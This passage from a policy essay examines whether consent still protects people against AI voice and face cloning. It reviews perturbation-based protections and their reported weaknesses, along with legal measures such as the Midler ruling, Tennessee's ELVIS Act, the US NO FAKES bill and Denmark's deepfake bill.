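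The duty might extend to social networks. Woods points out that the court relied partly on terms of use that let the company copy, modify and pass on users' content, and many platforms have similar terms. She also thinks the judgment leaves open how a site could find sensitive data without scanning everything, and how much proof of identity it would need. British courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it, which matters if the pupil's school is in Britain.

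Under the judgment, the duty to check consent before publication applies only to sensitive data. It would cover a fake advertisement offering sex in the teacher's name, but probably not a voice message asking parents to pay for a school trip, unless a court decides that the cloned voice is itself biometric data within Article 9. She could still ask a platform to erase the message if someone posted it there. If the fraudster telephones the parents instead, there is no platform to ask for her consent before the call.

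## The argument that consent no longer protects, premise by premise

The fraudster's call to the parents, made without anyone asking the teacher, suggests a general argument:

1. A usable sample of a person is tiny.
2. People cannot live normally without leaving such samples.
3. Copying needs neither the person's cooperation nor a lasting database.
4. Consent protects people only by controlling access to samples.

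Therefore, consent no longer protects people against copies.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows. A few seconds of speech or a single photograph gives a model most of what it needs to copy a voice or face, but a few texts usually don't do the same for a writing style. The argument is therefore much weaker for the essayist than for the teacher, the pupil and the voice actor. The other premises need more testing.

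### What people expose, and what others expose for them

*Hello, It's Me* (2021), a study of synthetic-speech attacks on people and on speaker-recognition software, describes three ways an attacker can get samples of someone's speech. He can record the person secretly in public, take audio from public video or audio clips, or, if he knows the person, use private recordings. The researchers assumed he would have less than five minutes of speech in total, and current systems need far less.

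These are assumptions about an attacker, and they don't measure how much speech people leave within reach. But the total matters less than whether someone who wants a copy can get one usable clip. A person with a single voicemail greeting in circulation and a person with 300 videos online are both open to cloning.

Most adults would find it hard to rule that out. A voicemail greeting is long enough, and so is an answer in a recorded meeting, a voice note that a friend forwards or a toast in a guest's wedding video. Faces are even more exposed, because they appear in group photographs, on staff pages and in the background of other people's holiday pictures. Other people control much of this material. The school published both the teacher's clip and the pupil's photograph, and the wedding guest may never think to ask for permission.

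Samples also stay useful for years. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, cite research in which a model trained on pictures of someone aged 20 could reliably recognise the same person at 30. A child's face changes faster, so the pupil's photograph will go out of date sooner, but someone could still use it before then.

Withholding samples still gives some protection. An extortionist who collects pictures from school websites can't get them from a school that has taken them down. But a classmate can take pictures with a phone, and the man who faked the Maryland principal's voice worked at the same school. The second premise is therefore close to true of copiers who know the person, and only partly true of strangers. It also depends on what counts as living normally. A retired man with no online accounts may leave almost no public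 samples, but the teacher would have to give up part of her job to do the same, and the voice actor all of his.

### Altering the samples instead

If people cannot withhold samples, perhaps they can publish ones that resist copying. Several programs add a slight disturbance to a recording or picture before its owner releases it. People are supposed to notice little or nothing, but a cloning model computes the wrong identity embedding and produces somebody else's voice or face. For a recording x, the program looks for the disturbance δ that minimises

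similarity(real voice, clone made from x + δ)

while keeping the difference between x and x + δ below a limit on what listeners can hear. The two aims conflict, because a larger disturbance confuses the model more but also sounds worse.

AntiFake, from Washington University in St. Louis, is a well-known program of this kind for voices. The university's *Defending your voice against deepfakes* reports a protection rate of over 95 per cent in tests on five speech synthesisers. Later results were less favourable. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) compared AntiFake with a new program that estimates which faint sounds the speech will mask and uses that estimate to set strict limits on the disturbance. A clone counted as rejected if speaker-verification software did not accept it as the person's voice. The table shows results for FreeVC, an open-source system that converts one person's speech into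 another's voice.

| Protection | Clones rejected | Estimated quality of the protected recording, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AntiFake, strongest setting tested | 95.8% | 1.57 |
| AntiFake, intermediate setting | 76.8% | 3.22 |
| AntiFake, weakest setting tested | 2.8% | 3.80 |
| Silence-the-Mimic | 98.4% | 3.80 |

AntiFake could stop nearly all the clones or leave the recording sounding good, but not both. Silence-the-Mimic, the newer program, did both in this test, but on another system the software rejected only 67.8 per cent of clones. Both programs had access to the encoder of the system they were trying to defeat, and the teacher would not have that for every system a copier might choose. Neither program had access to the workings of ElevenLabs, a commercial service. There, the rejection rate was 71.5 per cent for Silence-the-Mimic and 81.8 per cent for AntiFake, whose recordings again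 sounded much worse.

A rejection rate of 71.5 per cent means that more than a quarter of the clones passed. If the protection failed independently on each clip, someone with five clips would have about an 81 per cent chance (1 − 0.715⁵) of getting at least one clone that passes. The failures are probably not independent, since all five clips come from one voice, but the copier can keep trying until one clone passes.

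Other tests of voice protection also give mixed results. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested several protections on open-source cloning models and found that the copies generally got worse, and that an ordinary noise-removal program did not bring them back to normal. The most effective protection on most models was *SafeSpeech*, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built because they thought existing defences could not effectively prevent cloning. But *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a determined copier can undo a considerable part of the protection such programs give.

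The results for faces are just as mixed. *No Way To Steal My Face* presents a protection that reduced the likeness in all seven image generators tested. With one generator, average similarity to the real person fell from 0.382 to 0.036, and with another from 0.673 to 0.301. The best of five older protections lowered those scores only to 0.286 and 0.541. But with a third generator, the new protection reduced similarity only from 0.675 to 0.444, so those copies kept a good deal of the likeness.

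People can also weaken the protection by accident. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, tested eight earlier protections on portraits that had been resized and compressed, as happens when people share pictures. The resulting fakes were closer to what a copier would get from an unprotected photograph, even with a tool designed to survive compression on social networks. *No Way To Steal My Face* reports that its own protection stayed fairly effective after such changes, but it tested them one at a time, which Sun and colleagues warn can make a protection look stronger than it is.

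Artists have already been disappointed by a technical defence. *Glaze* (2023) describes a program that disguises an artist's style, and over 93 per cent of the artists surveyed for the paper thought it worked. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, then tested Glaze and two similar tools, asking online participants to compare imitations of protected and unprotected art. They concluded that copiers could easily get round all three, and that the tools gave artists "a false sense of security". Glaze's developers responded with a new version that protects against the specific attacks in the study.

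Radiya-Dixit and colleagues examined two programs that alter photographs to stop face-recognition systems from learning a person's face. They pointed out that a new version of such a program can't protect pictures that someone has already downloaded. A photograph altered once must defeat every later model, including models whose developers have studied the alteration. One of the programs, Fawkes, came out in July 2020 and was ineffective against a recognition model released the following March. The same problem applies to copying, since the copier can save a clip and wait for a better model.

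AntiFake's developers are more optimistic. In the *DeFake Abstract*, published by the US Federal Trade Commission, they argue that their method exploits a basic weakness of modern AI systems that is hard to patch, and that they can add new cloning systems to the program as they appear. This might keep the protection of new recordings up to date, but it would not help the teacher if someone saved her clip last year.

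Alteration also has the same limitation as withholding. It covers only the samples that a person, or someone acting for her, processes before release, so it does not cover the wedding guest's video. A school that publishes many clips might still find it worthwhile if the program is cheap and the altered clips sound normal, since it would make casual copying less reliable. But people who trust it too much could end up worse off if they post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

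### Copying without help or a database

The third premise is true of zero-shot cloning with an open-weight model, which needs only a sample from the person. It is less true of the actor's delivery and the essayist's style, which take much more material to copy.

A single copy does not need a database either. The user can delete the clip as soon as the fake message exists, which leaves a regulator with little to inspect. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) traces the central place of consent in privacy policy to a 1973 US government report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. Judging by its title, that report was concerned with institutions that kept files on people, whereas someone who clones a voice for one phone call need not keep one. Developers still keep large collections of speech for training, but regulating those would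 not stop a finished model from copying the teacher.

The copier still needs help from other people. Somebody has to develop the model and make it available, and a fraudster also needs a phone line and a way to receive the money. The teacher's refusal affects what these people do only if a law, a contract or their own conscience obliges them to respect it. Whether consent can protect her in that way depends on what it does besides controlling access.

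### Three jobs that consent does

Consent acts as a barrier when a copier cannot proceed without it. For example, a company that needed a speaker to spend days in a recording studio could not copy the voice unless the speaker agreed. According to the fourth premise, this is the only way consent protects anyone, but it also protects people in two other ways.

Consent also determines what other people are permitted to do. A surgeon and an attacker may make the same cut, and the patient's agreement is a large part of the difference. In *Murky Consent* (2024), the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove borrows the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's phrase "moral magic" to describe how consent can make an otherwise wrongful act legitimate. Consent matters even when the act is easy to do without it. A patient under anaesthetic cannot resist, but if she refused a second operation beforehand, the surgeon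 may not perform it.

Finally, lack of consent can be grounds for a claim after someone has been wronged. It helps establish who was wronged and what the other party should have asked for, as Bette Midler's refusal did after the Ford advertisement.

For voices and faces, the barrier has largely gone. The rule still applies, and is arguably more important than before because many more people can now copy a stranger's voice. The claim also remains for anyone who learns of the copy and is able to pursue a case.

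A defender of the argument could reply that a rule protects nobody unless people follow it or someone enforces it. That is right, but it changes the conclusion from "consent no longer protects people at all" to "consent protects people only against copiers who can be made to care about it." Copiers differ greatly in how far they can be made to care.

The voice actor mainly has to fear companies such as advertising agencies and games studios, which can be found and sued and have reputations to protect. His refusal can therefore still protect some of his income, provided that ignoring it costs a company more than hiring him. One more prohibition will do little to deter the fraudster who wants the teacher's voice. The pupil's classmates are somewhere in between. Some of them might not make a sexual image of him if they understood how serious it was, and those who did would be easier to find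 than a stranger abroad.

### The unlocked door

Being able to copy the teacher's voice easily does not give anyone the right to do it, just as an unlocked front door does not give a thief the right to take the television. If every lock in a town failed overnight, the residents would want new locks and more police, and they would still think a householder's permission mattered.

The comparison fails in several respects, mostly to the teacher's disadvantage. She cannot replace her voice as a householder replaces a lock, and she cannot call back every copy of the clip. Unlike a burglar, who has to visit each house, a copier can work through hundreds of people from another country. The copier also takes nothing they would miss, so the teacher may first hear of the fake from an angry parent. The parents, not the teacher, lose the money, and they can still fall for a copy of somebody else even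 if she guards her own samples perfectly.

A house also differs from a voice in having a boundary that everyone can see. People use their voices to be heard, and listeners are free to remember a voice, describe it or imitate it at a party. Imitating a stranger without permission is often not wrong, unlike walking into their house, which nearly always is. A law on copying therefore has to specify which copies need consent, and the comparison with burglary doesn't help decide that.

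### Older arguments against consent

Scholars criticised the law's reliance on consent well before voice cloning became easy, mostly for other reasons. Solove (2012), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argues that privacy law gives people rights and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits of each use of their data. He thinks these rights are necessary but cannot protect people as much as the law expects. People have too little time and knowledge to judge every request, yet once they agree, almost any collection, use or disclosure of their data becomes legitimate.

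Cloning poses nearly the opposite problem, because nobody asked the teacher about a clone, while Solove's typical internet user agrees to things she does not understand. Both problems arise because the law focuses on the moment of collection, when people cannot yet tell how their data will be used. Solove would shift the focus to later uses and add more rules about which are acceptable. Requiring consent to the copy as well as to collection is a step in that direction.

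Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that consent would fail even if everybody understood every notice, because companies can learn about the people who refuse from the people who agree. In their example, analysts at the US retailer Target used purchases by customers on its baby shower registry to work out what pregnant women typically bought, then searched for the same purchases in other customers' records. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this "the tyranny of the minority" because a few people's consent exposes everyone else.

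Speech models likewise rely on other people's recordings to copy the teacher. But a clone can harm her by attributing something entirely false to her, whereas Target's guess about a customer harmed the customer's privacy only if it was roughly right.

Barocas and Nissenbaum take their remedy from medicine. Before a patient signs the consent form for a risky trial, an ethics board has already decided that the likely benefits justify the risks, so her signature is not the only safeguard. The equivalent for copies would be to decide first which ones are unacceptable even with consent, and to ask for consent only for the others. Most countries already treat sexual images of children this way, so nobody has to establish whether the child consented.

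Nissenbaum's own theory, contextual integrity, gives consent an even smaller role. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that people should gather and share information in ways that suit the setting it came from and follow that setting's norms. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she denies that the right to privacy is a right to control personal information or to restrict access to it. If she is right, people can lose all control over access to their samples and still have a right to privacy, which directly challenges the fourth premise.

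The theory accounts well for part of the teacher's case. The school shares her welcome message with new families so they know who will teach their children. A fraudster who feeds the clip to a cloning model breaks the norms of that setting, even though the clip was public. The theory is less helpful with the fake message, because it deals with information about a person reaching the wrong people, and a request for money that she never made is not information about her. It also works best where people already agree on what is appropriate. People have had decades to form expectations about school photographs, but only a few years to form any about cloned voices.

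Legislators have been slower than scholars to adopt the theory. *The danger of contextual integrity*, an article critical of it, calls it perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded researchers in law and computer science, but notes that US state privacy laws still rely largely on notice and choice.

### Four hard cases

A comedian can imitate the prime minister without having a recording or anyone's permission, and few people think he should have to ask. If he phoned a bank in that voice and asked for a transfer, nearly everyone would object. The wrong is therefore in how he uses the imitation, not in making it. Nissenbaum's theory supports the same conclusion, because a theatre audience expects an impression and a bank clerk does not.

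It would be odd to forbid the comedian to perform the same sketch with a cloned voice. But a clone usually sounds closer to the original than an impression does, and someone could cut a sentence out of the sketch and circulate it as a real recording. That is a good reason to make him label the clone, though a weaker reason to give the prime minister a veto over satire.

**The consenting sound-alike.** Suppose the voice actor turns down a job, and the company instead clones another man who sounds very like him and accepts the fee. Everyone whose recordings the company used has agreed. Such resemblances may not be rare, at least as measured by a machine. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000. In a city of a million, about 100 people would match any given resident, although his friends could tell most of them from him at a glance.

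Because the other man consents, the actor's refusal does nothing to protect him, much as Barocas and Nissenbaum describe. But letting the actor veto the copy would be unfair to the other man, who has just as much right to earn a living from his natural voice. It seems better to ask whether the company is profiting from the actor's identity. If it advertised for a warm, low voice and chose the other man, the actor has lost a job to a competitor. If it searched for someone who could pass as the actor, or let listeners believe they were hearing him, the copy imitates the actor as well, and the other man cannot consent on his behalf.

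A dead person can neither agree nor refuse, and the GDPR does not protect their data. Unless they left instructions, the decision usually falls to their heirs. The heirs' consent can protect serious interests, but it does not protect the dead person's power to decide for themselves. A widow who objects to a clone of her husband, for example, may be defending his reputation, her own peace of mind or the income from his recordings.

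Heirs can also disagree. One daughter may want a copy of her late father's voice to read to the grandchildren, while another cannot bear to hear it. Under contextual integrity, a message he left for his family seems a more suitable source for a private recording than for an advertisement, but that doesn't resolve the daughters' disagreement.

**Some people consented before cloning existed.** The voice actors who signed unlimited contracts in 2005 gave their samples willingly and were paid, so the question is how far their permission extends. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that nobody can give proper notice of uses that no one has anticipated. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) also rejects the assumption that people can understand everything relevant to a choice when they make it.

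A company could answer that adults often sign open-ended contracts. A novelist who sold all the film rights to a book in 1990 may never have imagined streaming, and the price presumably allowed for some uncertainty about the future. That answer is reasonable if the company only wants to play the old recordings in new places, because the actor could put a price on their permanent use in 2005. It is much less convincing for a clone, which produces performances the actor never gave and competes with him for new work. He could hardly have set a price in 2005 for the company never needing to hire him again.

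Solove's proposal in *Murky Consent* would treat doubtful consent as a weak and restricted licence. The company could keep using the recordings it had paid for, but would need the actor's agreement before generating new speech in his voice. That might be hard on a business that had relied on the contract in good faith, so a court could give it time to negotiate or replace the voice.

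## New rights over copies of one's voice and face

Solove's weak licence would help the voice actor only if a court read his old contract that way. Legislators have been trying a more direct approach, requiring permission for the copy itself. Tennessee has such a statute, and similar bills have reached the US Senate and the Danish parliament. Under these measures, the teacher would have to show that someone published a realistic imitation of her without her permission, but not where the copier found her clip or whether an identity embedding is biometric data.

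This suits zero-shot cloning better than a rule about collecting samples, because nobody can watch every place where a sample might turn up, but a published copy can be found. But all three measures deal mainly with publication, so someone who clones the teacher at home and keeps the file to himself breaks none of them. In practice, the consent they require is nearly always consent to release the copy.

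### Property, dignity or copyright

Under the American right of publicity, a person's identity is something like property. The name comes from a 1953 dispute between two chewing gum companies over pictures of baseball players. A federal appeals court held that a player could grant one company the exclusive use of his photograph, and that the company could enforce the grant against its rival. People can license the right and, in many states, leave it to their heirs.

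In much of Europe the right instead falls under the law of personality, which protects dignity and self-determination. A German law of 1907 requires a person's consent before anyone publishes their portrait. It followed a scandal over two photographers who broke in to take pictures of Bismarck's corpse. A person can allow a particular use but cannot sell the right itself, and someone whose face has no market value still has a claim. The right has since become more like property. In 1999 Germany's highest civil court accepted that Marlene Dietrich's daughter could claim damages for the commercial use of her late mother's image.

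Denmark proposes to put the protection in its Copyright Act. The bill would let people forbid others to make realistic imitations of their faces available to the public, much as a musician can forbid unauthorised copies of a recording, but it would not give them authorship of their faces. *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* (World IP Review, 2026) places the bill in the dignity tradition, while *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026) calls it a copyright-based tool. Both descriptions are fair, since the bill uses copyright law for a purpose that has little to do with authorship.

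Performers have asked for more than one of these forms. Actors called for personality rights in a November 2026 letter. SAG-AFTRA, an American union for actors and broadcasters, had already released an open letter with more than 16,000 signatures supporting the Senate bill, which would create a property right. The two demands may be closer than they sound, because people often use "personality rights" loosely to mean any control over one's image, including the power to license it.

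### A singer hired to sound like Bette Midler

American courts dealt with unauthorised imitation long before software could do it. When Bette Midler turned down a Ford advertisement, the company's agency hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. The agency had permission to use the song, and the advertisement showed neither Midler's name nor her picture. California's statute on the use of a person's voice did not help Midler either, because the court read it as covering only her actual voice, and the voice in the advertisement was Hedwig's.

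The appeals court nevertheless ruled in 1988 that Midler had a claim under California's common law, which judges develop case by case. The court wrote, "A voice is as distinctive and personal as a face." A jury later awarded her $400,000 against the agency. Hedwig had agreed to sing and the agency had presumably paid her, but a sound-alike's consent did not entitle the agency to profit from Midler's identity.

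But the ruling covered only professional singers whose distinctive, widely known voices were deliberately imitated to sell a product. The teacher meets almost none of those conditions. The voice actor might struggle too, since millions of people may know his voice without knowing whose it is. The newer measures drop the fame requirement.

| Measure | Who is protected | What must be proved | Whom it binds |
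|---|---|---|---|
| *Midler* ruling, California, 1988 | Professional singers with a distinctive, widely known voice | Deliberate imitation to sell a product | Advertisers and their agencies |
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee, in force since July 2024 | Everyone | That someone published the voice or likeness, knowing it was unauthorised | Publishers of the copy, and suppliers of tools made mainly for unauthorised copying |
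| NO FAKES bill, US Senate | Everyone | That a highly realistic, identifiable replica went public without permission, and that the defendant knew or had received notice | Publishers of the copy, online services, and suppliers of tools aimed at particular people |
| Danish bill | Everyone, with an extra right for performers | That someone shared a realistic digital imitation without consent | Whoever shares it, and platforms through EU law |

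### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's statute on name and likeness dates from 1984 and owes much to the commercial use of Elvis Presley's name and image after his death. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024 extended it to voices. It defines a voice as any sound that people can readily identify and attribute to a particular individual, whether the sound contains the real voice or a simulation. The definition avoids the gap that the court in Midler found in California's statute, and so the teacher need not prove which program produced a clone, or even that a program did.

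The older law mainly covered advertising and fundraising. The 2024 act also makes people liable for publishing, performing or otherwise making someone's voice or likeness available to the public if they know that person has not authorised it. Faked speech in the Maryland principal's voice would fall within that wording even though it advertised nothing. The person copied can seek an injunction, damages and the copier's profits, and a violation can also be a misdemeanour. News, commentary, satire and similar uses are exempt to the extent that the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects them.

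The act also makes people liable for supplying an algorithm, software or service whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce an individual's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. This clearly covers a website that sells an imitation of one living singer. It is much harder to apply to a general cloning program, because the developer can point to other uses, such as audiobooks, dubbing and voices for people who have lost their speech. A court would have to decide what the program is mainly for, and how customers use it might matter more than how the developer describes it.

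Under Tennessee law, the right is property that its owner can assign as well as license, so a performer could sell it permanently while alive. It lasts for ten years after the performer's death, and longer if the heirs keep using it commercially. Record companies with exclusive contracts can sue on an artist's behalf. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) notes that the Senate bill borrows the provision on record companies and the basic idea of a right in one's voice and visual likeness.

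### The NO FAKES bill

S. 4591, the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, would create a similar right across the United States. Its amended text, the US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. The replica must show a performance or appearance that never took place, or materially change the fundamental character of one that did. The definition would not cover a cartoon of the teacher or an essay in somebody's style.

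Each person would have the right to authorise the use of such replicas. The right is property, but its owner can only license it while alive, not sell it, and creditors cannot take it in a bankruptcy. A licence from a living adult can last no more than ten years, must be in writing, and must include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. The version introduced in May allowed an authorised representative to sign for the person, but the amended version requires the person's own signature. A licence from someone under 18 can last no more than five years, needs a court's approval, and ends when they turn 18.

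These limits would not help the voice actors who signed away unlimited rights in 2005, because where a contract covers the conduct, the bill would impose liability only if the parties signed the contract after the bill became law. After a licence expires, a company could also keep using a film or recording that already contains an authorised replica, in line with the old licence, but it could not make new ones.

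Liability begins when someone makes the replica public. An ordinary person who shares one is liable only if he knows that it is unauthorised or deliberately avoids finding out, and he is not liable if he takes it down as soon as is feasible after learning that it is. Labelling it as AI-generated is no defence. The exceptions cover news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses, but a documentary loses its exception if it gives the false impression that the scene is authentic. None of the exceptions applies to a replica that depicts sexually explicit conduct, so a classmate who posted such an image of the pupil could not defend it as parody. The pupil's parents could sue on his behalf.

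The amended text also excuses a purely coincidental resemblance to someone who "has not achieved public recognition" or whose voice or likeness has no commercial value. This would usually protect a company that cloned a consenting man's warm, low voice and happened to sound like the actor, but not one that had deliberately sought someone who sounded like him.

As in Tennessee, the bill makes some toolmakers liable. It covers a product or service that is designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of "specifically identified" people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed by its supplier for that purpose. Suppliers of other tools are not liable for the replicas their users publish. These rules apply more readily to the older technique, fine-tuning, than to zero-shot copying, the current one. A file of weights fine-tuned on one singer's recordings and offered without her permission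 is clearly covered. A zero-shot model has no specific target until a user uploads a clip, so its developer is probably safe as long as nobody advertises it as a way to copy a named celebrity.

The person or their representative must first send the service a signed complaint. It must identify the person and the material, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that no exception applies. The service must remove the material as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. Sites that mainly carry users' uploads must also remove later uploads that match the original's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. If the service uses a cryptographic hash, which the bill permits, changing a single pixel produces a different code, so a slightly edited copy would need another notice. The uploader can object in a counter-notice, and the service may then restore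 the material after at least 14 days unless the complainant has sued.

A complainant who doesn't know who posted the copy can ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring the service to disclose what it knows about the uploader's identity. The clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order. This might help the teacher enforce her right against someone she couldn't otherwise find, although a careful copier will have given the service a false name.

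An individual would owe the greater of $5,000 per work or the victim's actual losses plus any profits from the copy. For a company, the minimum would be $25,000. An online service that has not tried in good faith to meet its duties could owe $5,000 for every unauthorised display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work. A court could add punitive damages for deliberate violations.

Even so, the bill would probably not cover the fraud that most threatens the teacher. It applies to the "public display, distribution, transmission, or communication" of a replica. "Public" seems likely to apply to the whole list, which would exclude a phone call to one parent. It could also exclude a fake picture that pupils share in a small private chat. The caller is already committing fraud, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act separately covers intimate images, but neither fact gives the teacher a claim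 under this bill.

The bill has not become law despite repeated attempts. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts the version introduced on 20 May 2026, with a companion in the House of Representatives, as the fourth in roughly three years, including a 2023 discussion draft. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June and reported the amended text on 24 June. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, describes the approval as unanimous, but at least four senators raised concerns, mostly about free speech.

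On 30 September Blackburn, one of the sponsors, asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The Senate could still hold an ordinary vote. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

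### The Danish bill

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced her bill on 8 October 2026. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that it would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without that person's consent. Performers would also get a right over imitations of their performances. Stampe had experienced such an imitation herself when someone turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak.

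The bill builds on a draft from 2025. According to AEPO-ARTIS's unofficial translation of that draft, *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), the general protection would apply to all natural persons, "including foreign nationals", but not in Greenland or the Faroe Islands. The protection would last for 50 years after the imitated person's death, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service.

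Unlike that fixed term, protection after death under the Senate's NO FAKES bill would depend partly on use. Every family would get ten years and could then renew for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if it could show authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. Having a recognisable recording on sale counts as use. A singer's heirs could therefore keep the right for decades almost automatically, while the teacher's would normally lose it after ten years. Under the Danish draft, both families would get 50 years, which fits a right based on dignity. Neither measure would settle the two daughters' quarrel over their father's voice, because having it read to the grandchildren at home is not publication.

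Denmark's bill exempts satire, parody and political or social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe leaves it to the courts to decide when satire is only an excuse, and admits that the line will be hard to draw.

The Danish bill's remedies are milder than American ones. When the government announced its plans, The Star's *Denmark seeks to make it illegal to spread deepfake images* (2025) reported that offenders would not face fines or prison, though they might owe compensation. The law firm Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* explains that under the draft a court could order the copies removed or destroyed, but only if the victim brought a case. Most people will not sue over a single video, so the bill's practical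 value depends on platforms.

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how platforms handle illegal content, national law can determine what is illegal. Once Danish law forbids sharing an unauthorised imitation, the person imitated can report it as illegal content without having to argue that it is defamatory or misuses her data, and she may not need to go to court.

Copyright law is still an odd place for such a right. Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch professor of copyright law, criticised the Danish plan and a similar Dutch one as the right idea in the wrong legal framework. A parliamentary question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025) put his criticism to the minister at the time. Copyright exists largely to help people share and exploit creative work through licences and payment, whereas people would usually use this right to stop sharing. Hugenholtz has a point in principle,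 and a right modelled on copyright may encourage people to treat a face as something to trade. But platforms already have staff and software to handle copyright complaints, and a victim who wants a video removed quickly may care more about that than about which law the right falls under.

The idea has broad political support. Nine parties signed the 2025 agreement published by Kulturministeriet, the Danish culture ministry. But the timetable has slipped. The 2025 draft was to take effect on 31 March 2026 and a later version on 1 July. Stampe now hopes for 1 January 2027. Denmark notified the draft to the European Commission, which issued comments on 3 February 2026, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). On 7 December 2026 Olson, a lawyer at the firm Zacco, was already writing of Denmark's "new deepfake regime" in the firm's sponsored article.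 That may mean parliament had adopted the bill, but the phrase does not establish that a final vote had taken place.

### The free speech objection

People who can forbid realistic imitations of themselves can also use that right to suppress speech they dislike. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues that NO FAKES would add another layer of internet censorship and fail to target the real privacy harms. Cruz asked on the Senate floor whether the bill might apply to the AI videos that President Trump shares, or to satire from sites such as The Onion.

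The bill's supporters reply that it exempts satire and commentary, and that critics can still say whatever they like about a politician. Critics can also draw him, hire an impressionist or use an obviously artificial picture, since the bill covers only highly realistic replicas made by computer. Blackburn presents it as a measure against scams that would plainly be illegal offline. These are fairly good answers to the claim that the right itself is censorship.

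It is a weaker answer to the complaint about procedure. A court might take two years to decide whether something is satire, but the platform has to decide when the notice arrives. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told Roll Call that the penalties give platforms a financial reason to remove lawful material. The bill does not penalise a platform for deleting a legitimate parody, but keeping up a video that turns out not to be parody could cost it at least $25,000. The bill reduces this risk for a platform that reasonably believes the material is not a digital replica. As worded, however, this does not seem to help a platform that knows the material is a replica but reasonably believes it is satire.

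The safeguards for uploaders are uneven. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as knowing misrepresentation. That should deter some politicians and celebrities from reporting jokes as violations. But a comedian who wants his sketch back must sign a counter-notice by hand in front of a notary, swear to it under penalty of perjury and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Even then the sketch may stay down for 14 days, and an election could be over by then. An anonymous satirist also has to give up his anonymity. Congress could fix most of this without changing the right, for example by accepting electronic signatures and extending the relief to reasonable mistakes about satire.

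Denmark's satire exception does not cover imitations that are misinformation and pose serious dangers to others. The think tank Justitia worried that this limit would create uncertainty, because Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", and a question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* took up the point. All satire that puts invented words in a minister's mouth is literally false, but it stays protected unless it also poses such dangers. A fake police announcement sending people towards a fire would plainly lose protection. It is much less clear whether a fake speech that might swing an election would.

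### Consent as a condition of the job

The other main worry is that employers can ask people to license the new right as a condition of work. Suppose a games studio offers a voice actor two days' work, and page nine of the contract lets it generate new dialogue in his voice for ten years. If he refuses, the studio will hire someone else. Cloning his voice without permission might have been risky for the studio before the new law. Under the law, the studio can make the cloning lawful by having him sign a standard form.

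Supporters of NO FAKES can answer that contracts of this sort already exist and are often worse. Under the bill, a person could not sell the right outright, and a licence would have to describe its uses and end after ten years at most. Banning such licences would also take an option away from performers who want it. An actor who is losing his voice to illness might be glad to license a copy of it, and a busy actor might like to be paid for work he doesn't have to do in person.

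The Senate bill's limits on licences address vague and endless contracts but do little about the pressure to sign. A ten-year licence covers a large part of a career, and a studio can still demand a new one with each job. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if the person could refuse without suffering for it, and she can withdraw it later. The Senate bill requires a signature and a reasonably specific description, and gives adults no general right to withdraw consent.

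Bargaining as a group is probably the better remedy. NO FAKES exempts licences from its ten-year limit and its requirement for a specific description if they are governed by a collective agreement that addresses digital replicas. The exemption assumes that a union can obtain terms an individual could not, such as a minimum fee for each use, so it depends on the union being strong. California took a related approach in 2024. There, a clause that lets a replica do work the performer would have done in person is unenforceable if it describes the uses too vaguely and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. A well-known actor will usually have both, but the teacher whose employer asks her to sign a form allowing an AI version of her to greet new families at the school may have neither.

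## Controls inside generation services

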